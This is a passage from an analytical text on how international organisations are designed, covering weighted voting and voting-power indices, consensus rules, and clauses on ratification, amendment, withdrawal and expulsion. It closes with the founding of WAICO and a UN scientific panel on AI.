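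### Votes by trade: the cocoa agreement of 2026

Votes can also be based on something other than money. Governments adopted the latest cocoa treaty in Geneva on 13 February 2026. It continues an organisation whose exporting and importing members have opposing interests in the price of cocoa. Article 10 of the treaty, UNCTAD's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2026* (2026), gives the exporting members 1,000 votes in total and the importing members another 1,000, however many members each side has.

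Each exporter receives five basic votes, and the rest go to exporters in proportion to their average exports over three years. Importers share their votes in proportion to average imports, with a minimum of five each. No member may have more than 400 votes, and any surplus goes to the others on the same side. This limit does not apply to the European Union, which casts the votes of all its member states as one.

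An annex sets out the votes for the membership of October 2025. Of the 23 exporters' 1,000 votes, 115 are basic votes and the other 885 are distributed according to trade. Côte d'Ivoire has 400, Ghana 169 and Ecuador 95, while Brazil, which grows cocoa but consumes most of it at home, has five. Without the cap, Côte d'Ivoire would have had roughly 418 votes, based on the treaty's export figures for 2021 to 2024. The three importing members are the European Union with 947 votes, Russia with 34 and Switzerland with 19.

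Members must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two thirds of the votes cast by exporters and two thirds of those cast by importers. Abstentions do not count, but at least five exporters and a majority of the importers must be present. If a proposal fails because of three or fewer members on one side, the council votes again within 48 hours, which allows time for persuasion.

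If every exporter votes, a proposal needs 667 of their 1,000 votes. The exporters other than Côte d'Ivoire have only 600, so the cap limits Côte d'Ivoire's weight but leaves it with a veto. Only a cap of 333 or lower would have removed the veto. The European Union can carry or defeat any proposal on the importing side by itself. Russia and Switzerland cannot change the result with their votes, but they could prevent a vote if both stayed away, since one importer out of three is not a majority. The United States, a large importer, is not a member. If it joined, the Union would still have about 790 of the importers' votes, well above two thirds.

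The two-block design nevertheless achieves its main purpose. Neither producers nor consumers can outvote the other side on price policy, and admitting new members cannot change the balance between them. Article 24, which appears in Chinese in UNCTAD's *2026 年国际可可协定* (2026), divides the budget in proportion to votes, so Côte d'Ivoire owes 20 per cent, the European Union about 47 per cent and a member with five votes a quarter of one per cent. A government that exaggerated its trade to gain influence would therefore have to contribute more to the budget.

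### Two tests for one decision

In 1994, governments restructured the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund for environmental projects in developing countries. Donors wanted votes weighted by contribution, as in the World Bank, and developing countries wanted one vote each, as in the United Nations. The governments combined both methods. If the GEF's council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating countries and of countries that have given 60 per cent of the contributions. With 186 participants, the first test requires 112 countries, so 75 can block a decision however little they give. A few donors can also block one if they together account for more than 40 per cent of the money.

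Both groups accepted the rule because neither can spend the fund against the other's wishes. The drawback is that either group can block a decision, so in practice the council relies on consensus.

The International Seabed Authority protects more interests. If its council cannot reach consensus, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and a majority in any one "chamber" can block it. The consumers, investors and exporters with reserved seats each form a chamber of four, and the developing states elected to the other seats form a fourth chamber. If all 36 members vote, three investors can defeat a proposal that the other 33 members support.

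The chambers have the opposite effect when the Authority's expert commission recommends a mining company's plan of work. The plan goes ahead unless two thirds of the council, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it, so two of the four investors can prevent a rejection. The general rules on mining, however, need consensus.

### Votes are not power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. Three combinations can win: the first and second members, the first and third, or all three. The Banzhaf index counts, for each member, the winning combinations that would lose without it.

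- In the combination of the first and second members, both are decisive.
- In the combination of the first and third, both are decisive.
- When all three vote together, only the first is decisive, because it can still win with either of the others.

The first member is decisive three times and the other two once each, so their shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The member with 49 votes has the same power as the member with one.

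The founders of the European Economic Community made this mistake. In its Council from 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision on a proposal from the Community's executive needed 12 of the 17 votes. Because every other country had an even number of votes, the others could never reach exactly 11, so Luxembourg's vote could not change the outcome under this rule until the Community enlarged in 1973.

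The same method measures the effect of the veto. The Security Council has 848 winning combinations, and each permanent member is decisive in all of them. An elected member is decisive in only 84, those in which it and exactly three other elected members join the five permanent members. A permanent member therefore has 16.7 per cent of the power and an elected member 1.7 per cent, a ratio of about ten to one, although each has one vote.

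The sociologist James Coleman proposed a related measure of how easily a body can act, which is the share of all possible combinations of yes votes that win. The fifteen members of the UN Security Council can combine in 32,768 ways. About 30 per cent of these combinations would win if any nine votes were enough, but only 2.6 per cent win with the veto.

*Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech, 2002) applied such indices to the IMF and found that on ordinary decisions the United States has a larger share of power than of votes, because the remaining votes are scattered among many smaller holders. All these calculations treat every combination of votes as equally likely. They leave out alliances, skilled chairmanship and the ability to withhold funding, so they describe the voting rule but cannot predict the outcome of a vote. They are still worth running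 on a draft statute because they take only an afternoon and would have exposed Luxembourg's problem.

### What the research has found

In *Balancing design objectives* (2015), Daniel Blake and Autumn Lockwood Payton gathered the formal voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations and compared them statistically with the organisations' other features. They argue that founders balance three aims. Each government wants control over decisions that affect it, which favours unanimity or extra votes for powerful states. Founders also want members to comply, and a government is more likely to carry out what it has agreed to. They also want the organisation to respond in time, which favours majority voting. No rule serves all three aims best, so the choice depends on which aim matters most to the founders.

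Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks treat voting as one part of an organisation's authority. They distinguish delegation, where states hand tasks to staff or independent bodies, from pooling, where states decide together and give up their vetoes. Their score for pooling combines the voting rule with whether the decision binds members and whether they must ratify it, so a majority vote on a recommendation scores low. In their study of 72 organisations, *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (2015), they found that those with many members tend to delegate and pool more. Organisations with a wide range of tasks delegate more but pool less. Governments seem more willing to risk being outvoted when they know in advance what the votes will be about. A later dataset by Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, *Measuring International Authority* (2017), covers 76 organisations from 1950 to 2010.

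The finding on scope is the most useful one for a drafter. It suggests that governments may accept majority voting when the mandate is narrow, and may ask for their vetoes back if negotiators widen the purpose clause late in the talks. But these studies compare organisations that founders designed for different conditions. Governments that trust one another may choose majority voting and also cooperate well, in which case the rule did not cause the cooperation. Both datasets also record formal rules, which can differ from practice. The WTO's rules provide for voting, for example, but its members usually decide by consensus.

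Most evidence on what happens after a voting rule changes comes from the European Union, which moved one subject after another from unanimity to weighted majorities. Jonathan Golub (2007), in *Survival analysis and European Union decision-making*, found that majority voting shortened the time taken to pass laws. Ministers still adopt most laws without anyone voting against, so much of this effect appears to come from the possibility of a vote. The Union also has a court and a large budget, and is difficult to leave, so its experience is a poor guide to organisations that members can leave easily.

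### Deadlock or departure

The WTO is the usual example of the drawbacks of consensus. Its members opened a round of trade talks in Doha in 2001 but never reached the broad agreement they had planned. In 2024, more than 120 members supported adding an investment agreement to the WTO's rules that would have bound only those that joined it, but India and South Africa blocked it.

The rule for appointing judges to the WTO's appeal court did the greatest damage. The court needs three judges to hear a case, and members appoint them by consensus, with no provision for a vote if consensus fails. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment because it believed that the judges had exceeded their powers. By December 2019 only one judge was left. A government that loses a case can now avoid a final ruling by appealing, because the court cannot hear the appeal. Over several years, members proposed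 more than 80 times to start filling the vacancies, and the United States objected each time.

Supporters of consensus in the WTO can point to agreements on customs procedures in 2013 and fishing subsidies in 2022. They also argue that a trade rule has little effect if the largest traders have voted against it. However, consensus does not make members equal, because a large trader's threat to leave can influence the outcome more than a vote. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) describes how the United States and the European Community concluded the talks that created the WTO by leaving the old GATT and joining the new organisation. Any country that refused the whole package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

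Majority rule has the opposite weakness, because outvoted members may opt out or leave. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which needs three quarters of the votes cast, adopted a ban on commercial whaling by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Norway used its right to object and later resumed hunting. Japan tried for decades to reverse the decision, then left in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters. The ban still saved many whales, because most countries complied and Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic when it left. A consensus rule would probably have produced no ban.

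The same year, the UN conference on the law of the sea voted on its treaty after nine years of seeking consensus. The treaty passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted no, and most industrial countries stayed out because of the chapter on seabed mining. The majority had written rules for the industry without the support of the countries that had the technology and capital for it. Governments had to renegotiate the chapter in 1994, when they added the chambers. Most industrial countries then joined, though the United States still has not.

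The whaling and seabed votes had different results because the whaling majority could achieve much of its aim without the losing side, while the seabed majority could not. The most useful question to ask about any proposed majority rule is therefore whether members that lose a vote could make the project fail by leaving. If so, the statute should give them some protection, but otherwise a veto mostly lets them demand concessions in return for their consent.

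If a statute fails to protect an indispensable minority, that minority may protect itself by other means, such as threatening to withhold money. In 1985 the US Congress voted to cut the American contribution to the United Nations unless large contributors received more votes on the budget. The General Assembly kept one vote per state, but in December 1986 it agreed that a committee should settle the outline of the budget by consensus. The United States gained most of what it wanted without a change to the Charter.

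A statute can set different voting rules for different kinds of decision. A simple majority of the votes cast is enough for agendas, requests for information and the publication of reports, because a member that loses the vote gives up little. Budgets justify a two-thirds majority or, if a few members contribute most of the money, both a majority of members and a majority weighted by contributions. For rules that bind members, drafters can require a fixed period of talks, say six months, and then allow a vote that needs a high majority in each of the main groups of members. A right to opt out makes such a vote easier to accept, but it suits only rules that would still achieve their purpose if one member stayed out.

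Appointments should never depend on consensus alone. The statute can provide for a vote after a set number of weeks and let the outgoing judge or official stay until a successor takes over, so that nobody gains by delay. A member should have no vote in decisions about its own breach. The League of Nations' founders included such a rule for disputes, and the WTO's founders achieved much the same for trade rulings by making them almost impossible to block.

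## Setting the rules for entry into force, amendment, withdrawal and expulsion

The last few articles of a statute set out how many states must ratify it before it takes effect, how members can amend it, and how a member can withdraw or be expelled. Negotiators often copy these articles from an older treaty in the final days of a conference, but they can cause serious trouble. The entry-into-force clause of the nuclear test ban treaty has kept it out of force since 1996, and the lack of a withdrawal clause in the WHO Constitution contributed to a dispute with the United States over about $260 million.

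### How many ratifications, and whose

A low ratification threshold lets an organisation start quickly, but perhaps without the states it most needs. Founders can guard against this by naming some of the states that must ratify, though this gives each named state some power to delay the project.

| Treaty | Who must ratify | Open for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | The five permanent members of the Security Council and a majority of the other signatories | June 1945 | October 1945 |
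| IAEA Statute | 18 states, including three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States | October 1956 | July 1957 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | No |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Any 60 parties | Not yet | No |

Under Article 110 of the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could have prevented the Charter from entering into force by not ratifying it. This was reasonable because the Council could not work without them, and the requirement caused little delay because all five wanted the United Nations to exist. The Charter entered into force four months after it was signed, once all five and 24 of the other 46 signatories had ratified it.

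The IAEA's founders could not count on such unity. According to David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), the United States gave the Soviet ambassador an outline of a statute in March 1954, three months after Eisenhower's speech. The Soviet Union wanted all states to renounce nuclear weapons first. On 1 May the United States replied that it would create the agency with or without the Soviet Union. Britain produced the first full draft that December. In early 1955 negotiations began in Washington among a group that grew to eight countries, five of them invited as uranium producers. The group planned to set up the agency itself and then invite other states.

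The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955, and the American threat to go ahead alone may have helped bring it in. In August the United States sent the draft to every member of the United Nations and its specialised agencies. *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977) reports that 81 states adopted the Statute on 23 October 1956. Seventy signed it three days later, according to the Michigan Law Review article *Atoms for Peace*. The small group had saved time because its draft was already close to the final text on the agency's structure.

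A footnote in the United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) lists the dates of ratification, which show how the threshold worked. The eighteenth state ratified on 16 July 1957, but by then only one of the five named states, the Soviet Union, had done so. Britain, Canada, France and the United States deposited their ratifications on 29 July, and the Statute entered into force that day. The requirement for named states therefore delayed the agency by 13 days. No single government could have blocked it, because only three of the five had to ratify.

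The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 ratify it. These states took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Britain, China and Russia insisted on a rule that would include India, Pakistan and Israel, because they did not want to give up testing while those three remained free to test. India objected that other countries were trying to impose a treaty on it, and has never signed.

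The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, which raised to nine the number of states whose ratification is still needed for the treaty to enter into force: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. More than 170 other states have ratified. They may hold conferences on how to speed up ratification but cannot lower the threshold.

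The threshold lets the government most hostile to the treaty decide when it enters into force for everyone else, though supporters can argue that a ban without China or India would have been worth little. The negotiators could have required, say, 40 of the 44, or let the states that had ratified bring the treaty into force among themselves after five years. Such a fallback would also have made holding out less useful.

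### Preparatory commissions

An organisation that starts with no staff, budget or building can spend its first year arranging them. Founders therefore often set up a preparatory commission, a temporary body that works between signature and the first meeting of the new organs. The WHO's interim commission of 18 states went beyond preparation and helped Egypt fight a cholera epidemic in 1947, before the WHO Constitution was in force.

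An annex to the IAEA Statute set up the agency's preparatory commission. Under Article XXI, the annex took effect on the day the Statute opened for signature, so the commission did not have to wait for ratifications. The Statute named twelve of the commission's 18 members, and the negotiating conference chose the other six. The commission could borrow from the United Nations to pay its expenses. It hired staff, drafted the first budget and rules of procedure, studied where the headquarters should be, and negotiated a draft agreement with the United Nations.

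The preparatory commission also chose the states to fill the seats on the first Board of Governors that the Statute reserved for advanced nuclear countries and certain suppliers. Because states on a preparatory commission may decide who first governs the organisation, the commission's membership deserves as much attention as the council's.

The test ban treaty's provisional preparatory commission has worked in Vienna since 1996. It has built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But the commission cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion until the treaty enters into force. Governments also receive its data whether or not they have ratified the treaty, which gives them less reason to ratify.

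### Leaving the hardest part to an annex

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. It cannot open for signature until the WHO's assembly adopts an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them, and it then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force (WHO, 2025). The members left the details to the annex because they still could not agree on them. Under the planned system, countries would quickly supply samples and genetic data and get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines in return.

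Habibi and Phelan (2025) explain in *Building the Ship while Sailing* that many developing countries regard the sharing system as essential after the unequal distribution of vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Under the main text, participating manufacturers are to set aside 20 per cent of their production for the system during a pandemic emergency, which settled one disputed point. Negotiators had about nine months to settle the rest. Habibi and Phelan note that an earlier, non-binding framework for influenza viruses took more than four years.

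The negotiators missed the deadline. On 1 May 2026, WHO (2026) announced that they needed more time, and the assembly granted it later that month, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reported in October that the negotiators had not yet agreed which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, or to whom an advisory group should report. In November, they aimed to submit the annex to the assembly in May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

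Tying signature to the annex protects the countries that care most about it, because rich countries would have less reason to compromise on sharing vaccines if they could bring the rest of the agreement into force first. But the uncontroversial parts, including the rules on disease prevention and health workers, have to wait as well. Founders who tie signature to an annex should at least set a date after which states can sign without it, perhaps with some of their duties suspended until it exists.

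The WHO finished another set of pandemic rules much sooner. Its assembly amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. They needed no ratification, because such regulations bind every member that does not opt out. The United States and several other countries opted out.

### Amendments that bind everyone

Some organisations can amend their founding statutes by a vote alone. In the FAO, an amendment that creates no new obligations for members takes effect once it wins two thirds of the votes cast, provided those votes come from more than half of all members. The FAO used this procedure to open its membership to the European Community in November 1991, and the Community joined the same month.

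Other statutes require ratification after the vote, and differ on what happens to members that do not ratify. An amendment to the IAEA Statute needs two thirds of the votes cast in the General Conference and then acceptance by two thirds of all members, after which it binds every member. The UN Charter has a similar rule, but also requires ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council. Under Article 27 of the Pandemic Agreement, an amendment also needs acceptance by two thirds of the parties, but it binds only those that have accepted it.

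The first method can bind a state to obligations it voted against, so the IAEA Statute lets a member leave whenever it is unwilling to accept an amendment. The US Congress planned for this in a law of August 1957, reproduced in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018). If the Senate formally refused its consent to an amendment that was adopted anyway, US participation would end, apart from the spending needed to settle outstanding matters.

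The Pandemic Agreement's method binds no party without its consent, but it can leave parties under different versions of the same treaty. That is tolerable for a duty to report disease outbreaks but unworkable for the composition of an organ, since a council cannot have 35 seats for some members and 43 for others. A drafter can use both methods, so that amendments on organs and voting bind all members, while amendments that add duties bind only those that accept them.

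### The enlargement that has waited since 1999

The IAEA's General Conference voted on 1 October 1999 to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43. The resolution, *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (1999), provides 18 seats for the most advanced nuclear countries and 25 elected seats. The agency's three earlier amendments had each taken effect within about five years, so delegates had no obvious reason to expect a long wait.

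In July 2025 the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) listed 68 acceptances, when two thirds of the membership was 120. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* lists 70, after Niger accepted in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026. Forty-one states had accepted by the end of 2004, and only 29 have since. At that pace, the 50 still needed to reach 120 would take more than 35 years. China, India, Russia and the United States are not on the list.

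Part of the difficulty is that the number of acceptances needed rises with the agency's membership, according to an IAEA leaflet. The agency had about 130 members in 1999, so roughly 87 acceptances would have been enough then. Fixing the requirement at that number would have helped, but 70 acceptances would still fall short. Governments that already sit on the Board often have little to gain from a larger one, and for many others a seat every few years is hardly urgent enough to take up parliament's time.

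Even 120 acceptances would not be enough. The resolution also requires the Board and the General Conference each to approve, by 90 per cent of the votes cast, a list that assigns every member to a region. If 150 members voted, 16 could defeat the list. Assigning regions is sensitive, as Kazakhstan's complaint about states without a regional group showed. Arab states, for instance, have long resisted admitting Israel to the group for the Middle East and South Asia.

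The Pandemic Agreement bases the number of acceptances an amendment needs on the number of parties "at the date of the adoption of the amendment", so the threshold does not change as states join or leave. This wording also prevents the dispute that the parties to the Basel Convention had over which date to use. Founders could also set a time limit, so that an amendment without enough acceptances after ten years goes back to the plenary for another vote. They can also leave the number of council seats out of the treaty and let a large majority of the plenary change it.

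### Technical rules that change without a new treaty

ICAO, the civil aviation organisation, has to update its rules much faster than governments ratify treaties. It keeps them in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, on subjects such as pilots' licences, aircraft noise and accident investigation. Articles 37, 38 and 90 of the convention let its Council change them as follows:

1. The Council adopts a new standard by two thirds of its members, or 24 of 36.
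2. The standard takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council so decides, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval. With 193 members, that would take 97.
3. A state that cannot or will not comply must notify ICAO of the difference between its own rules and the standard.
4. ICAO informs the other states, so that they know which rules apply where.

After a Malaysian airliner disappeared with 239 people on board in March 2014, the ICAO Council adopted a standard in November 2015 requiring airlines to track aircraft over oceans at least every 15 minutes. The standard applied from November 2018. By contrast, the ICAO assembly's 2016 decision to enlarge the Council to 40 seats changes the convention and needs 128 ratifications. It had still not taken effect almost ten years later.

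The procedure works partly because airlines have strong reasons to comply. Another country can refuse aircraft or pilots that fall below the minimum standards. In a field without such pressure, states could notify differences until little of the common rule remained. The procedure's legitimacy is also open to question, because 24 governments can set a default for 193. Supporters answer that states consented to the procedure when they joined and can still opt out. Even so, a statute should define which subjects belong in an annex, because a council could otherwise use technical rules to settle political disputes.

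### Notice periods, lock-in periods and silence

Statutes also differ in how soon a member may leave. A lock-in period prevents members from leaving during the first years, while a notice period delays departure after a government announces it.

| Organisation or treaty | When a member may give notice | When it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | After the treaty's first 20 years | One year later |
| IAEA | After the Statute's first five years, or whenever it will not accept an amendment | No notice period stated |
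| ILO | At any time | Two years later, if it has met its financial obligations |
| UNESCO | At any time | At the end of the following calendar year |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Two years after it enters into force for that party | One year later |
| United Nations and WHO | No clause | No clause |

The IAEA Statute's initial restriction on withdrawal ended in 1962 for all members, whenever they joined. The Pandemic Agreement's two-year restriction runs separately for each party, so it also applies to states that join later. Because the IAEA Statute requires no notice period, North Korea could leave within days of the Board suspending most of the agency's aid to it in June 1994. The agency considered North Korea's safeguards agreement still in force because it was based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Founders can keep inspections going after a member leaves by putting them in a separate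 agreement like this one, or by stating that they continue for some years.

A notice period gives the withdrawing state and the other members time to bargain. In October 2018 the United States gave one year's notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, because it thought the organisation's rates made parcels from China too cheap to send. The other members called a special congress, which in September 2019 let countries with large volumes of incoming mail begin to set their own rates. The United States then withdrew its notice. Other members may reasonably fear that this success will encourage more threats.

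A state can sometimes leave an organisation whose statute has no withdrawal clause. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this only if the parties intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it requires at least twelve months' notice. The UN's founders left out a withdrawal clause because they feared it would encourage withdrawals, but they also declared that the organisation would not force a member to stay in exceptional circumstances. In January 1965, Indonesia announced that it was leaving. When it returned in September 1966, the UN treated it as a member that had stopped cooperating rather than withdrawn, so it did not have to apply for admission again.

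### The American withdrawal from the WHO

The WHO's founders also left a withdrawal clause out of its Constitution, though their conference accepted that a member could leave if it could not accept an amendment that changed its obligations. The US Congress wanted a firmer right, and its June 1948 resolution authorising the country to join reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that the United States paid in full what it owed for the WHO's "current fiscal year". The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, referred this condition to the first World Health Assembly, which unanimously accepted the American ratification in July 1948.

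Other members had no such reservation. When the Soviet Union and its allies announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving, the WHO did not recognise their withdrawal and listed them as inactive members. They began returning in the mid-1950s and paid only a token share of their dues for the years they had missed.

President Trump first gave notice of US withdrawal from the World Health Organization in July 2020, but President Biden cancelled it on his first day in office in January 2021, before the one-year notice period ended. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and the United States considered itself to have left on 22 January 2026. It had not paid its 2024 and 2025 dues of about $260 million.

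The American government argued that the 1948 resolution did not make payment a condition of leaving. Critics replied that the assembly had accepted the reservation as a whole, including the promise to pay. The text supports the critics' view that the money is due, since it requires the United States to meet its obligations in full. It is less clear whether failure to pay prevents withdrawal. It is also unclear whether "current fiscal year" means the year of the notice or the year of departure, and the WHO has since moved to two-year budgets.

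The WHO has little power to collect unpaid contributions from a departing member. Its Constitution lets the assembly suspend the vote of a member in arrears, but this puts no pressure on a government that no longer wants to vote. The WHO could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but the opinion would not compel payment. A reserve fund that kept a departing member's deposit until the member had paid its debts would have been more useful.

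The case also shows that one member's special right can affect the others. Argentina, which had made no reservation in 1948, announced in February 2025 that it would follow the United States in withdrawing. The WHO then had to decide how to treat this withdrawal, since its Constitution has no rule for it.

### Leaving 66 organisations at once

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered American withdrawal from 66 bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The effect of the order depends on the legal form of each body. The UN climate convention of 1992 requires one year's notice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has no treaty to leave, so the United States can stop attending and return whenever it wishes.

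Rejoining can be harder than leaving. The US Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin on the basis of that vote or would need a new two-thirds vote. Founders can make this easier by letting a former member rejoin by notification within a few years of leaving, once it has paid its debts.

### Suspension and expulsion

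Statutes usually allow members to act against another member for unpaid dues or for serious or repeated breaches of the organisation's rules. The IAEA Statute lets the General Conference suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote, on the Board's recommendation, but does not mention expulsion. Article 6 of the UN Charter allows expulsion, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the veto applies. Britain, France and the United States vetoed the expulsion of South Africa in October 1974. The General Assembly then rejected the South African delegation's credentials and kept the country out of its meetings until 1994.

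The Council of Europe's statute has a stricter standard and no veto. Article 3 requires members to accept the rule of law and human rights. Under Article 8, the Committee of Ministers may suspend a member that has seriously violated this duty and ask it to withdraw. If it refuses, the committee may end its membership.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers suspended it the next day. On 15 March the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly called for Russia's removal by 216 votes to none, with three abstentions. Russia gave notice of withdrawal the same day, which would normally have let it remain a member until the end of the year, but the committee ended its membership on 16 March.

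Supporters of expulsion argued that an organisation founded to protect human rights would lose credibility if a member could start a war of aggression and stay. Earlier leniency had also achieved little. The parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegation's vote after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, and Russia later stopped paying its dues. In 2019 the assembly let the delegation return on terms that Russia could accept.

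The main objection is that expulsion also punished people in Russia, who lost access to the European Court of Human Rights. The court limited this loss by continuing to hear cases about events up to 16 September 2022, six months after the expulsion, and more than 17,000 applications against Russia were pending on that date. But Russia passed a law against carrying out judgments that became final after 15 March 2022, so most of these applicants could expect little more than a formal finding in their favour.

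Suspension is easier to reverse, but it can also lead members to leave. The West African organisation ECOWAS suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after military coups. In January 2024 the three announced that they were leaving immediately, although the ECOWAS treaty requires one year's notice, and they formed their own confederation. ECOWAS insisted on the full year and tried during that time to persuade them to stay, but failed.

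The case for a power to expel is strongest where the organisation gives members something they could misuse, such as confidential information or a vote on other states' conduct. If the organisation's main job is to monitor its members, expulsion may do more harm than good, because it would end monitoring of the worst offender. A statute for such a body could let members remove a violator's vote, council seat and benefits while still requiring the violator to accept inspections.

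### How often members leave and organisations die

In *Hello, goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945, or roughly three a year in total. They tested which features of states, organisations and world politics were associated with withdrawal. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, when another important member had already left, and when fewer of the organisation's members were democracies. Nationalist governments were not the main explanation.

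Their later book, *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), treats withdrawal and suspension as ways to bargain for change that also damage the reputation of the state concerned. The postal dispute fits this account well, but the American departures of 2026 fit it less well because the United States made few specific demands of most of the 66 bodies. As with the studies of voting rules, the data cannot show whether a longer notice period would itself have kept any state from leaving.

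In *Death of international organizations* (2020), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni examined some 560 organisations founded since 1815 and found that nearly four in ten had ceased to exist. Some handed their work to a successor, as the League of Nations did to the United Nations. In *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021), she identified outside shocks such as wars and economic crises as a leading reason organisations cease to exist. Those that were new, had few members or lacked a central structure were the most vulnerable.

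An organisation can also continue to exist legally while doing little. Julia Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified international economic organisations by what they did. About 52 per cent were working towards their goals, 10 per cent were dead, and 38 per cent were "zombies" that still existed but made little progress. The active ones tended to be more independent of their members and better at attracting capable staff.

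The studies give drafters more reason to build a strong secretariat early than to make exit difficult. A wide membership seems to help an organisation survive, although large organisations may also last because they deal with problems every government has. New organisations are most at risk in their first years, so a preparatory commission that has already hired staff and secured money probably helps more than a long lock-in period.

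## Two AI bodies already founded: WAICO and the UN scientific panel

States have recently used both of the main legal routes, resolution and treaty, to found AI bodies. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating a scientific panel on AI and a yearly forum for governments. In July 2026, 29 states signed the treaty to create WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai. None of these bodies has a clear power to tell governments or companies what to do. The panel and WAICO differ in membership, funding and who controls what they produce.

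### From a proposal to 38 signatures

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described the plan as a counterweight to Western rule-making, offering poorer countries training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. By June 2026 China was speeding up preparations, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

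Serbia's government approved participation in WAICO on 25 June 2026. Tanjug's *Serbia becomes WAICO founding member* (2026) reported that this decision made Serbia a founding member, although nobody had yet signed the agreement. "Founding member" is so far a political title, because WAICO will have no legal members until the agreement enters into force.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), there were 29 signatories that day, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Eight more states signed two weeks later, according to China Central Television: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets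 with Foreign Representatives* (2026), while diplomats in Beijing signed for the others.

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists these 37 states by region in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia (where SESEC puts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India, Japan, the United States or any EU member state. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 states have nearly half of the world's people, but their populations add up to about two fifths.

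The official count had risen to 38 by November. On 6 November the Standing Committee of China's legislature approved ratification, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry's spokesman, said that China was the first to ratify and described WAICO as still being set up. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that two more states had ratified, so it was probably not yet in force.

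### What WAICO is for

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, sets out the main articles in a commentary on the agreement. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes and Article 3 gives it six functions, which he finds partly overlap with the purposes. The functions fit some purposes better than others:

| Purpose in Article 2 | Functions in Article 3 that could serve it |
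|---|---|
| Develop and apply human-centred AI that is available to all | A platform that matches members' needs with suppliers; joint work on open-source AI |
| Expand cooperation in an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment | Scientific cooperation; coordination of AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards; work with other organisations |
| Narrow the gap in access to AI | Help with building skills and capacity; the matching platform |
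| Address AI's risks together, and promote safe and trustworthy AI | Coordination of governance rules; sharing of best practices; promotion of global governance in line with the UN's work |

WAICO's purpose concerning risk has the weakest support in its list of six functions. WAICO can compare members' rules and encourage agreement between them, but the list does not include testing AI models, collecting accident reports or investigating a member's conduct. WAICO could still do some of this with volunteers. If it tried to test a company's model against a government's wishes, that government would object that the founders had left testing out of the list, and the International Court of Justice's reasoning on the WHO and nuclear weapons would support the objection.

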